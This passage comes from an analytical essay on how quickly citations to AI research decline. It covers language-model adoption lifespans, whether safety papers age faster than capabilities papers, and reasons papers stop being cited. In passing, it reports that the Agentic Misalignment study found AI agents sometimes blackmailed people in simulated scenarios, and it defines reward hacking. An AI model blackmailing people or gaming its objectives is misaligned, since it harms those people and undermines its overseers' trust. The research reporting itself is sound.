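- Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak in which yearly adoption is at least half of its maximum.

If a model's adoption reaches half its maximum at age one, peaks at age three and falls below half at age five, its time to peak is three years and its lifespan is four. Unlike a half-life, the lifespan doesn't depend on how many citations come before or after that period. Both measures can be the same for a model with fifty adopting papers and one with thousands, because each is relative to the model's own peak.

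To reduce the effect of random variation, Trišović estimated these values by fitting a parabola to each model's yearly counts. For 57 models, the parabola rose and fell within the observed period.

The combined curves for each release year peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 3.4 for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. Across individual models, time to peak fell by 27% and lifespan by 23% with each later year of release. Trišović calls this a "capability treadmill", in which scientists have to switch models before developing reliable methods for using the old ones.

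### Whether the lifespans really shrank

Trišović's data end in 2025, so she could follow models from 2019 for seven years but models from 2023 for only three. If the release year counts as age 0.5, the 2019 models have data for ages 0.5 to 6.5 and the 2023 models for ages 0.5 to 2.5. The table compares her results with the length of these periods. The lifespans are approximate and were calculated from the curvature of her combined curves, assuming that each curve peaks at 1.

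| Release year | Time to peak (years) | Middle of observed ages | Approximate lifespan (years) | Span of observed ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2 |

The peaks are all close to the middle of the observed period, and the lifespans are almost as long as the period. If each of the 57 models had peaked exactly in the middle, Trišović's method would have shown time to peak falling by 19% a year. If each lifespan had equalled the span of observed ages, it would have shown lifespans falling by 24% a year, slightly more than the 23% she reports. The length of observation could therefore explain most of the fall in time to peak and all of the fall in lifespan.

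Trišović's main check was to remove the newest models. The yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27% to 24% without the 2023 models, and to 18% without the 2022 models as well. She argues that it would have dropped towards zero if the limited data had caused it. But the remaining models were still observed for different lengths of time. If each had peaked halfway through its observation period, the yearly fall would also have shrunk gradually, from 19% to 17% to 15%, so this check can't distinguish a real fall from an effect of the limited data.

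She also tried lifespan thresholds between 30% and 70% of the peak, instead of half. The yearly fall stayed between 22% and 23%, which was almost inevitable because changing the threshold widens or narrows every parabola by the same proportion, so the percentage difference between release years stays the same.

Other checks are more useful, although they address different problems. The results barely changed when Trišović kept only one model from each family, such as the family containing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Fitting more flexible curves gave peaks at similar ages, so the timing of the peaks probably doesn't depend on the choice of a parabola. The fall in time to peak was slightly larger after controlling for model size.

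Release year also predicted lifespan much better than a model's design or openness did. Release year and size together accounted for 92% of the variation. Trišović suggests that competition from newer models matters more than a model's own features. However, release year also determines exactly how long she could observe each model, so we would expect a close relationship if the observation period were driving the result.

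Comparing models at the same age is fairer and still gives some evidence of a real change. Models from 2019 took about four years to peak, so their use was generally still growing at age 2.5. By that age, 19 of the 21 models from 2023 seemed to have peaked. Leaving out models that were still rising can't explain the difference, because Trišović excluded only three for that reason, and only one of them was from 2023.

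The evidence for the 2023 models is thin, though. Each model's parabola is fitted to only three yearly counts, and three points determine a parabola exactly, whether or not the counts are accurate. Trišović advises caution with these estimates. They also depend on a fall in the 2025 counts, and her copy of the Semantic Scholar database dates from February 2026. If it was still missing some papers from late 2025, a model could appear to be declining when it wasn't.

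Even if the change is real, it may not be a steady trend. Adding the time to peak to the release year puts every group's peak between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. A single event could explain this, such as the wave of much stronger models that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Models from 2019 would then have taken longer to peak because they came out several years before it, and models released afterwards would not necessarily peak sooner. Extending the 27% trend would put the peak for models released in 2026 at about seven months after release, but the data don't support extending it that far.

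In 2025, six years after their release, RoBERTa Large and GPT-2 were still at almost 80% of their peak adoption. Of the 26 pre-2022 models that Trišović ranked, nine were still above half of their peak, so their lifespans had not ended.

Researchers therefore probably moved on from the 2023 models sooner than from the 2019 ones, but the rates of 27% and 23% are not reliable. A better test would follow every group for the same number of years and keep the models that were still rising, using statistical methods designed for incomplete lifetimes.

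### Why a tool's lifespan differs from an idea's

Even a perfect measure of how long researchers use a language model would not show how long the ideas in its paper last. A researcher who switches from LLaMA to LLaMA 2 stops using the first model but still relies on much of the knowledge behind it, because LLaMA 2 builds on LLaMA.

Trišović designed the study to measure the adoption of tools. She left out papers on new attention mechanisms (a component of language models) and on model compression, because scientists cite those papers for their techniques. Her adoption counts also exclude background citations, which authors often use to credit an idea. She says the results measure adoption rather than intrinsic value.

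Tools can also disappear for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If a company withdraws a model that it offers only through an online service, research with that model has to stop, but anyone can keep running a model that is available for download. A finding made with an old model may still be true even if other scientists can no longer repeat the experiment.

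## Whether AI safety papers age faster than capabilities papers

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how quickly citations to safety papers and capabilities papers decline. Researchers have counted safety papers, sorted them by topic and listed the most cited ones, but they haven't tracked those papers' citations from year to year. The counts do show how fast the safety literature has grown, and growth alone is enough to lower the average age of the papers it cites.

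The nearest comparison that follows papers forward from publication is between AI-related papers and other scientific papers, and it doesn't separate out safety papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that citations to AI-related papers rise faster in the first years after publication and fall faster after their peak. However, it measures speed by the change in the number of citations per year, and AI-related papers receive more citations to begin with. A paper that drops from 20 citations a year to 16 loses twice as many as one that drops from 10 to 8, although both lose 20%. The result therefore doesn't show that AI-related papers have a higher ageing rate.

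### Which papers count as safety

The most complete counts cover all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used their titles and abstracts to sort them into four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class covers work on the most capable models and on misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

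| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 |
| All accepted papers | 2,701 | 3,669 | 4,674 | 4,998 | 6,619 | 8,905 | 12,249 |
| Safety share | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted another 999 safety papers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found similar results at ten conferences, including ones on NLP and AI ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers in order to study whether safety research deals with racial harm. A first screening found 3,172 candidate safety papers, and a closer reading of their abstracts kept 2,182. A second model repeated the closer reading, and its decisions about which papers to keep matched the original ones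 in 85% of cases.

The two classifications differ on the largest topic in early safety research. In Silva's data, more than half of the 2020 safety papers were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. At the three machine learning conferences, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. Silva's sample includes NLP conferences, which may explain part of the difference. The difference matters for measuring ageing because only the early papers have long citation records.

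*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines safety much more broadly, including general robustness and explainability. It used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences. Silva matched 1,882 of its safety papers to the *Whose Safety?* data. The first screening had put only 27% of them in Silva's safety class, with about 31% in the reliability class and 32% in general machine learning.

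*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) covered an even wider range of work, drawing on three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and including ethics, policy, fairness and privacy. The journal with the most technical safety papers in its results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. An ageing rate calculated from these papers would partly reflect classical AI and older machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which many researchers would regard as ordinary work on performance.

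Toner and Acharya (2022) used both keywords and citation clusters to find safety papers in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Their employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had grouped the world's research papers into clusters by how they cite one another. From 42 clusters with some safety vocabulary, they chose eight that contained a large share of relevant papers. These eight held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the roughly 1.9 million in all AI clusters.

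This method is awkward for studying obsolescence because it uses citations to group the papers. A major update to the map in August 2021 broke up the original clusters before Toner and Acharya had published their results, so they could give only the closest new equivalents. If citations within a cluster dropped from one version of the map to the next, the new boundaries might be the cause.

### How much growth alone would change

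Between 2019 and 2025, safety papers at the three machine learning conferences grew at about 0.74 a year, and all accepted papers at about 0.25. Silva's data give almost the same rate for safety, 0.73. Suppose that safety papers and other papers have the same ageing rate, 0.15, and that each literature cites only itself. Growth and ageing add together in reference lists, which gives these results:

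| | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (g) | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Ageing rate (d), assumed | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Synchronous half-life | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Mean citation age | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Diachronous half-life | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

The safety literature's half-life is less than half that of the wider literature, even though individual safety papers lose their appeal no faster than other papers. The wider literature's references would be equally young only if its papers aged at a rate of 0.64 a year, more than four times as fast as they do.

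These figures are only an illustration. Real reference lists in machine learning are older, with a median citation age of about four years on arXiv in 2022, partly because they include decades of earlier work. Safety's growth was also uneven, with the number of papers more than tripling between 2023 and 2024. The growth rate is sensitive to the tiny number of papers in the first year, and starting from 2020 instead lowers it from 0.74 to 0.67. Searching arXiv for safety-specific phrases and counting each paper once gives 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, a growth rate of 0.60, which would make the half-life 0.9 years.

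The assumption that safety papers cite only one another is the least realistic. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship links joined people in the same camp, but the camps were safety and ethics, so the figure is only weak evidence of how often safety researchers cite capabilities work. They chose co-authorship over citations partly because they considered citations a noisy measure of intellectual influence.

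*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* reports that almost 40% of the works cited in reward model papers are also about reward models. That figure is probably too high, because the search terms included general words such as "policy". If 40% of a safety paper's references went to safety papers and the rest to the wider literature, its synchronous half-life in the example would be about 1.2 years, and the gap would shrink by roughly half.

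Reward models also show how reference lists alone can mislead when a topic is growing. Papers on reward models cite younger work than papers on evaluation metrics do, and the share of their citations that go to work more than three years old has been falling sharply. This doesn't show that knowledge about reward models goes out of date faster, because the number of papers mentioning reward models was growing quickly, while the number mentioning evaluation metrics fell in 2024. That difference would make reward model papers' references younger even if the two kinds of paper aged at the same rate.

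Some older work still performed well, too. CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric for judging translations, was much smaller than the two best language models on a reward model benchmark, but it did better on the harder translations from English into German and Chinese. It chose the better translation 77% of the time on average, against 74% and 70.5% for the language models. It did worse on translations into English.

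Following safety papers forward removes only some of this bias. Suppose other machine learning authors always give the same small share of their references to safety. The number of those references grows at 0.25 a year, while the number of safety papers that could receive them grows at 0.74. Citations from these authors to a given safety paper then fall at 0.74 + 0.15 − 0.25, or 0.64 a year, and halve in 1.1 years. In practice, the share has probably risen as the field has grown, which would slow the fall.

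### Why safety papers might age faster

Many safety papers describe how particular models behave, such as whether a chatbot deceives its users. If a finding interests people only while they use the model studied, the paper should lose citations when a newer model replaces that one.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* provides a partial test of this argument. Its dataset contains 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from annual reviews of the field. A language model scored 477 of them according to how much their main result depended on access to the most capable models of the time:

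| What the main result required | Share of all scored work | Share of highly cited work |
|---|---|---|
| No model, or only less capable ones | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Less capable models were enough, but stronger ones helped | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| One of the most capable models | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Few results depended on having the latest model. For example, the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* found that AI agents sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated scenarios. Models from several developers did this, including some well below the best available, so the finding should stay relevant after any one of them is withdrawn.

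But the scores describe what researchers needed to get a result, not whether the result holds for later models. A finding about a small model from 2020 could be just as specific to that model as a finding about the best model of 2025. Only 12% of the scored work needed no model.

The highly cited work depends more on strong models, but this doesn't show whether it ages quickly. "Highly cited" here means many citations per year since publication, which measures popularity and favours recent papers near their citation peak. Papers from before 2023 spent their first years in a small field with few authors to cite them, and 88% of them needed no model or only less capable ones. Part of the difference between the two columns could therefore come from publication dates.

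Safety papers may also age faster because many of them present attacks or defences. One team finds a way around a model's safeguards, another blocks it, and a third defeats the new defence. Each step gives researchers a reason to cite the latest method instead of the one before. Silva found that safety research has moved in this direction, with work on robustness, defence, controlling what models can do and assessing threats rising from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025.

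Such a shift could raise the field's average ageing rate even if each type of paper kept ageing at the same rate. Suppose papers on individual attacks or defences age at 0.25 a year and all other safety papers at 0.10. The shift would raise the average from about 0.13 to 0.19. Both rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how quickly papers on individual attacks or defences stop being cited.

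The existing evidence is about the most famous papers, which have continued to be cited often. In Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters, the two most cited works were the 2014 and 2015 papers that introduced adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a model to misclassify them. The 2015 paper had more than 6,000 citations when Toner and Acharya wrote. Both papers set out a problem that later researchers kept working on, so their citation counts aren't evidence of what happened to the hundreds of papers proposing particular solutions.

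Computer security has had the same contest between attackers and defenders for much longer. In Nguyen and Eger's data for 2022, references in arXiv's security category were as old on average as those in machine learning. Security was growing more slowly, which tends to make references older, so its papers may age slightly faster. But the category also includes cryptography, and a mathematical proof about a cipher should last longer than an attack on one version of a program.

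### Why they might age more slowly

Some safety papers describe a problem without tying it to a particular kind of system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers working on robots or language models can cite the paper for that idea.

Toner and Acharya found several old works among the most cited in their clusters. In the three clusters on reward learning, in which a system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback, the most cited works dated from 2009, 2004 and 2000. In another cluster, on the future and risks of AI, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) ranked first, followed by *Concrete Problems*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also list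 conceptual papers as influential, including one on corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

Lists like these are weak evidence of slow ageing. Citation totals never fall, so a work that collected most of its citations ten years ago can still be near the top. The works may also be cited for reasons that have little to do with safety. Toner and Acharya suspect that many authors cited *Mind Children* for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that computers find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning.

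Capabilities research also has durable papers, such as the 1997 paper on long short-term memory. The argument that safety papers age more slowly would need evidence that conceptual papers last longer in safety than in capabilities, or that they make up a larger share of safety research than of capabilities research.

Theoretical papers don't seem to make up a large part of the safety research at conferences. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, studies idealised decision-makers mathematically and accounts for only 37 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Even if those 37 never aged, the average for safety papers would barely change. Theory may be better represented outside conferences, where citations are harder to count.

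Both arguments are about types of paper rather than fields. A capabilities paper that reports a record benchmark score probably ages as fast as a paper about a new attack, and a paper that introduces a training method can last as long as one that states a safety problem. Any difference between safety and capabilities papers is likely to depend on the mix of types in each group, which has changed a lot since 2020.

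### Topics that rise, fade or become ordinary machine learning

Some safety topics are growing, such as interpretability, where a fairly narrow search of arXiv finds 69 papers from 2021 and 657 from 2025. Others have faded, such as agent foundations and early philosophical work on the long-term future of AI. Still others have been so successful that most researchers no longer think of them as safety.

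A topic's share of papers can shrink because the rest of the field grows. In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (6 of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about 8 of 1,282). Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared, but the number of papers hardly changed. These figures don't show that researchers abandoned the topic or that its older papers lost their citations.

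Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a safety topic that became ordinary machine learning. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* recounts, researchers introduced the method in 2017 for games and robotics, and a 2018 essay proposed reward models as a way to align AI systems with what people want. Language model developers then adopted RLHF to make their products follow instructions. The number of arXiv papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

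This makes it hard to decide which papers to compare. If early RLHF papers are classed as safety but recent ones as capabilities, a study that counts only citations from safety papers will miss most of the early papers' influence. Suppose an early paper received 100 citations in its third year, 50 of them from safety papers, and 200 in its sixth year, 20 of them from safety papers. Its annual citations from safety papers fell by 60% even though its total annual citations doubled.

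Moving the early papers into the capabilities group creates a different error. In a hypothetical group of ten safety papers, nine each fall from 10 citations a year to 4, while the tenth, on RLHF, rises from 100 to 400. Citations to the whole group rise from 190 to 436, but without the RLHF paper they fall from 90 to 36. Moving this paper, the group's most successful, would make safety appear to age quickly and capabilities appear to age more slowly.

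Using the median paper instead of the total would reduce this problem, because one exceptional paper hardly affects a median. But reclassifying a whole topic can still change the median. The opposite error is to count every recent RLHF paper as safety, including those that only try to improve performance. Safety would then seem to grow faster, which would make its reference lists look younger.

It was unclear whether reward learning counted as safety research even before RLHF became popular. Toner and Acharya called it an awkward fit for safety, because much of the work in their clusters aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. The highly cited papers from 2000 and 2004 could reasonably be classed as safety or capabilities research, so even decades of continued citation would be weak evidence about the durability of safety research.

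This classification problem is separate from absorption, in which people use an idea without citing its source. Both would make successful safety research seem to disappear.

### Work that citation indexes miss

A lot of safety research first appears in forum posts, company reports and other places that citation databases cover badly. Juric and colleagues noted that many interesting ideas existed only in preprints, blog posts or blog comments, which they thought made the ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. They also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, although they acknowledged that some researchers discuss safety mainly there.

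The missing work includes some of the most influential research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability research at five AI companies and six American universities. Its main source, OpenAlex, contained no papers from Anthropic and left out papers published on company websites, so the researchers collected work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own sites. With those additions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.

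Blog posts are hard to track through citations, even in a dataset designed to include them. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* could match only 409 of its 521 items to citation counts, so more than a fifth have no citation record to follow.

These gaps could make safety research look either longer-lived or shorter-lived. If a database leaves out forum posts from the early 2010s, it also leaves out references to them, so the average reference looks too recent. When an author later turns a post into a paper, the database dates the idea from the paper, which also makes it look too recent.

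Authors who once cited safety work only in forum posts may now publish at conferences. The database would then count their citations for the first time, so older safety papers would seem to gain readers they already had, and to age more slowly than they do. The same thing happens in any field when a database adds new journals, but it is probably a bigger problem in safety, which moved into mainstream conferences within a few years.

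### A test that would settle the question

The best test would start with safety and capabilities papers that were similar when they came out, then follow both forward:

1. Classify each paper by its main aim at the time of publication, and don't change the label later.
2. Match each safety paper with about five capabilities papers from the same conference and year that had a similar number of citations in their first two years.
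3. Count the citations to every paper in each later year, for the same number of years.
4. Record whether each citation comes from a safety paper, another machine learning paper or a different field.

Matching papers by conference and year gives both groups the same time to collect citations, so observation time can't create a false difference between them, as it may have for the lifespans of language models. Matching on early citations is necessary because popular papers can have longer half-lives even if they age at the same rate. It would also help to match papers by whether their authors work at a leading AI company. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* found that these companies contributed to 36% of the items with known affiliations but 52% of the highly cited ones.

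Hindsight makes it hard to label papers as safety or capabilities research. A language model trained in 2026 might classify a 2020 paper on RLHF as ordinary machine learning because RLHF has since become standard practice. People labeling the papers today could make the same mistake. A careful study would use written rules based on each paper's stated aim and report results with and without RLHF papers.

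Researchers could divide each paper's citations in the fourth year after publication by its yearly average over the first two years, then compare that ratio with the ratio for its matches. They could also use the half-life from Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues. Many recent papers wouldn't have fallen to half of their peak citations yet, so the analysis would have to treat their half-lives as incomplete instead of leaving those papers out.

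If safety papers lost citations faster than capabilities papers, knowing where the citations came from would help to explain why. A faster loss among both safety researchers and everyone else would probably mean that safety papers were ageing faster. If the loss was faster only among safety researchers, it would be more likely that a large number of new safety papers had displaced the older ones, or that their topic had moved into general machine learning.

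The main obstacle is the small number of early safety papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted only 114 from 2019 to 2022, and few of those have a long record:

| Full years of citations by the end of 2026 | Publication years | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 | 2019 | 9 |
| At least 6 | 2019–2020 | 35 |
| At least 5 | 2019–2021 | 66 |
| At least 4 | 2019–2022 | 114 |

Suppose the change in a paper's citations over three years typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. By a rough calculation, a study of 114 safety papers, each matched with five capabilities papers, would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.08 in the yearly ageing rate. It would probably detect the difference if safety papers aged at 0.25 and capabilities papers at 0.15. It could easily miss a difference between 0.20 and 0.15, even though the diachronous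 half-lives would be 3.5 and 4.6 years. The sample would be too small to compare topics within safety.

Adding more conferences would help a little. Of the 2,182 safety papers at Silva's ten conferences, 2,022 date from 2023 to 2025 and 160 from 2020 to 2022, compared with 105 from 2020 to 2022 at the three machine learning conferences. The arXiv search finds 778 from 2021 and 2022 alone, but preprints have no conference, so researchers would have to match them by arXiv category and month of posting. They could also adopt a broader definition of safety, but then they would mostly be measuring how robustness and explainability papers age.

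Waiting until the end of 2028 would help more. By then, 585 safety papers from the three conferences will have at least four full years of citations, enough to detect a difference of between 0.03 and 0.04 under the same assumptions. Almost two-thirds of them will date from 2024, so the result will mainly describe safety research published after ChatGPT's release and may not apply to older, more theoretical work.

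## What it means when a paper stops being cited

The studies so far measure how quickly papers lose citations. That speed measures the depreciation of knowledge only if researchers stop citing a paper when it is no longer useful. But they can stop citing work they still rely on or keep citing work that no longer helps them.

### Five reasons for losing citations

A paper may stop being cited because someone refuted its result, something better replaced it, its idea became common practice, researchers forgot it while it was still useful, or they lost interest in its topic. The citation curve can look the same in each case. We don't know how common each cause is, but individual cases show how much the loss of knowledge can differ.

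Refutation is common in work on adversarial examples, where some researchers propose defences and others try to break them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that ICLR had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly. These defences hid the information attackers use to find image changes that fool a model, without making the models much harder to fool. Little useful knowledge was lost, because the defences had never given the reported protection. A refuted paper can also keep its citations for years if later papers cite it as a warning.

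In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced machine translation systems that translated short phrases using statistics from existing translations. The older systems lost most of their practical value because neural networks translated better, so a fall in citations to papers about them would reflect real depreciation. But some knowledge from that period outlasted the systems, including BLEU, a method for scoring translations that NLP researchers still cited heavily in 2019.

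Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, has become common practice. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) found that many papers name the method without citing the work that established it. No knowledge is lost in such cases, because researchers still use the idea.

A method can also stay useful while most researchers overlook it. In 1927 Edwin Wilson published a way of calculating the margin of error around a proportion, such as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) found that citations to his paper began to rise sharply only in 1999, although his method improves on the normal approximation that researchers commonly used. If a model passes ten tests out of ten, the normal approximation gives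 a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail. Wilson's interval runs from 72% to 100%. Some statisticians probably used his method without citing him, but those who relied on the normal approximation missed a better method that was still as useful as when he published it.

Neural networks have gone out of fashion more than once. Interest fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on what the simplest networks can compute, recovered in the 1980s and later fell again. NLP researchers largely ignored the 1997 paper on long short-term memory until neural networks became popular again in the 2010s. While a topic is out of fashion, its papers are of little use to most researchers because few work on problems the papers could help with. The papers can become useful again as long as somebody can still find and understand them.

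### Using an idea without citing it

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described absorption as "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that authors stop citing its source. Papers on general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 article. According to Meng and colleagues, Merton considered this the highest level of acknowledgement. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, called the same effect "the obliteration phenomenon" in 1975. His index could not measure it, because a citation index contains only references.

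To count uncited use, researchers have to search the full text of papers for an idea's name. In *Mining full-text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation*, McCain (2015) searched economics, management and psychology articles from 1987 to 2011 for two concepts from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making. "Bounded rationality" means that people decide with limited information and time, and "satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough. Of the economics articles that mentioned bounded rationality, 82% did not cite Simon for the term, but only 43% gave no reference for it at all. The other 39% cited somebody else.

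In *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, McCain examined a sample of articles on bounded rationality and found that most of those substitute references were to works that cited Simon. Use without any reference was fairly rare in the articles that discussed the term in their main text. Counting such uses also requires careful searching. In the later study, 62% of the psychology articles found for bounded rationality turned up only because the term was in the title of a work they cited.

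Meng and colleagues automated the search for "hidden citations" in 708,484 physics papers on arXiv. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups phrases with the papers that authors cite after using them. A phrase counted as a catchphrase if it pointed to a single topic at least 95% of the time, and a paper counted as foundational if it received at least 5% of its topic's citations. They recorded a hidden citation whenever an author used a catchphrase without citing any of the topic's foundational papers.

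On average, foundational papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as explicit ones. Meng and colleagues call these figures provisional because their method works at the level of topics, and dividing a topic's credit among individual papers is imprecise. As with Simon, much of the credit went elsewhere. In three of the four topics they examined most closely, about 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited a foundational paper.

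These totals don't show how much of the decline in citations is due to absorption, because authors can leave out a reference even when an idea is new. A better guide is the chance that a paper naming a topic also cites one of its foundational papers. This chance drops by about 20% over 20 years, or 0.011 a year. If a paper's ageing rate is 0.10 a year, removing the effect of absorption would lower it to 0.089 and lengthen the diachronous half-life from 6.9 to 7.8 years. If the drop is instead 20 percentage points, say from 50% to 30%, the decline is 0.026 a year and the half-life becomes 9.4 years. Either way, absorption would explain only a small part of the fall in citations.

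The effect may be larger for the oldest ideas. The topic model couldn't identify "Schrödinger equation" as a catchphrase, because authors who use the term today mostly cite papers newer than Schrödinger's from 1926. The model also misses authors who use an idea without naming it. But an author who mentions inflation in passing may not be using the theory.

Papers with catchphrases tend to be highly cited. The foundational papers averaged 434 explicit citations, compared with 1.4 for all physics papers in the collection. Meng and colleagues found that more than 10% of papers with about 500 citations or fewer may also acquire hidden citations, but they looked for foundational papers only among the 9,999 most cited. We therefore don't know how often ordinary papers stop being cited because of absorption.

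### How well citations record influence

A reference doesn't prove that the cited work influenced the author, or even that the author read it. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints to estimate how often authors copy references from other papers. One famous physics paper had 4,301 citations, and 196 of them contained an error in the volume, page number or year. Only 45 of these errors were different, and the most common appeared 78 times. Since authors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, the 151 repeats were probably copied.

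Each new misprint therefore led to an average of 3.4 copies. If correct references spread the same way, each reference that an author took from the original paper also led to 3.4 copies, so about 23% of references came from the original. Allowing for new errors that authors make while copying lowers the estimate to 22%. Across twelve famous papers, the estimate ranged from 11% to 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations.

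They call authors who copy references "non-readers", although they concede that copying doesn't prove an author never read the paper. An author might read a paper and then copy its page numbers from another reference list to save time. In the survey behind *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), only about 11% of researchers admitted copying references to papers they had never read. Some may not have wanted to admit it, so the true share of unread references probably lies between the two estimates.

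Copying references could make citations decline even if papers never lost any value. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled equally good papers whose authors choose a tenth of their references at random from the previous year's papers and copy the rest from those papers' reference lists. If every paper has 30 references and the number of papers published each year stays constant, the average paper receives 3 citations in its first year, 2.7 in its second and 2.4 in its third. Its citations keep falling by 10% a year, so they halve every 6.6 years.

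In the model, a paper's scientific quality has no effect on whether authors copy a reference to it. Simkin and Roychowdhury defend this assumption by pointing to the writings of Jacques Lacan and Gilles Deleuze, which had about 10,000 and 8,000 citations even though the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont had argued that they were nonsense. But the model matches real citation counts well only if some papers are more attractive than others, and quality could be one reason they are. The model shows that citations can decline without any depreciation, but not that this usually happens.

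Researchers may cite a paper they have read even if it had little influence on their work. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed researchers who had published papers in 2015, asking each how much two of their references had influenced their research choices. In total, 9,380 researchers rated 17,154 references. They rated 54% as having minor or very minor influence, at most something like an extra sentence in the discussion. They rated only about 18% as having a major influence, such as determining the choice of theory or method.

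References with a single citation had a 6% chance of being a major influence, compared with 16% for those with 1,000 citations. Reputation could explain some of this difference. When Teplitskiy and colleagues showed citation counts to a random group of authors, that group gave lower quality ratings to papers in the bottom half of their field by citations. The counts made little difference to the ratings of papers in the top half. A fall in citations could therefore be partly self-reinforcing, if a low count discourages people from reading a paper that is still useful.

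Reference lists also leave out a lot. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) examined articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, to find out what had influenced them. Most of the influence was uncited. Authors cited some types of influential article but not others, so the omissions weren't random. Authors also used a lot of work that is rarely or never cited. A field like this could lose a large part of its useful literature without any change in its citation statistics.

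There is still a reasonable case for using citations to measure the impact of large groups of papers. *What do citation counts measure?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2008) reviews studies of why authors cite, and reports evidence that their motives are consistent enough for citations to be a reliable measure of impact. Undeserved citations and missing ones mostly cancel out over thousands of papers. However, the review also calls the studies' results "scarcely reliable", because the study designs vary widely and other researchers can hardly replicate the results.

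The errors affect measurements of obsolescence only if they change as papers get older. If 54% of citations reflect little influence at every age, leaving them out lowers the totals but doesn't change the half-life. But suppose this share rises from 54% for new papers to 70% for ten-year-old ones, while total citations fall from 100 a year to 50. Influential citations then fall from 46 to 15, a drop of 67% instead of 50%. Teplitskiy and colleagues don't report influence by the age of the reference, and their 15 fields don't include computer science, so the size of this error in machine learning is unknown.

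### Papers that find readers decades later

If neglected papers often became popular later, it would be a mistake to treat low citation counts as a permanent loss. The usual name for such a paper is a "Sleeping Beauty". Ke and colleagues looked for them among 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, each with at least one citation. Earlier studies had used arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep and how popular it must become, so Ke and colleagues gave every paper a score instead:

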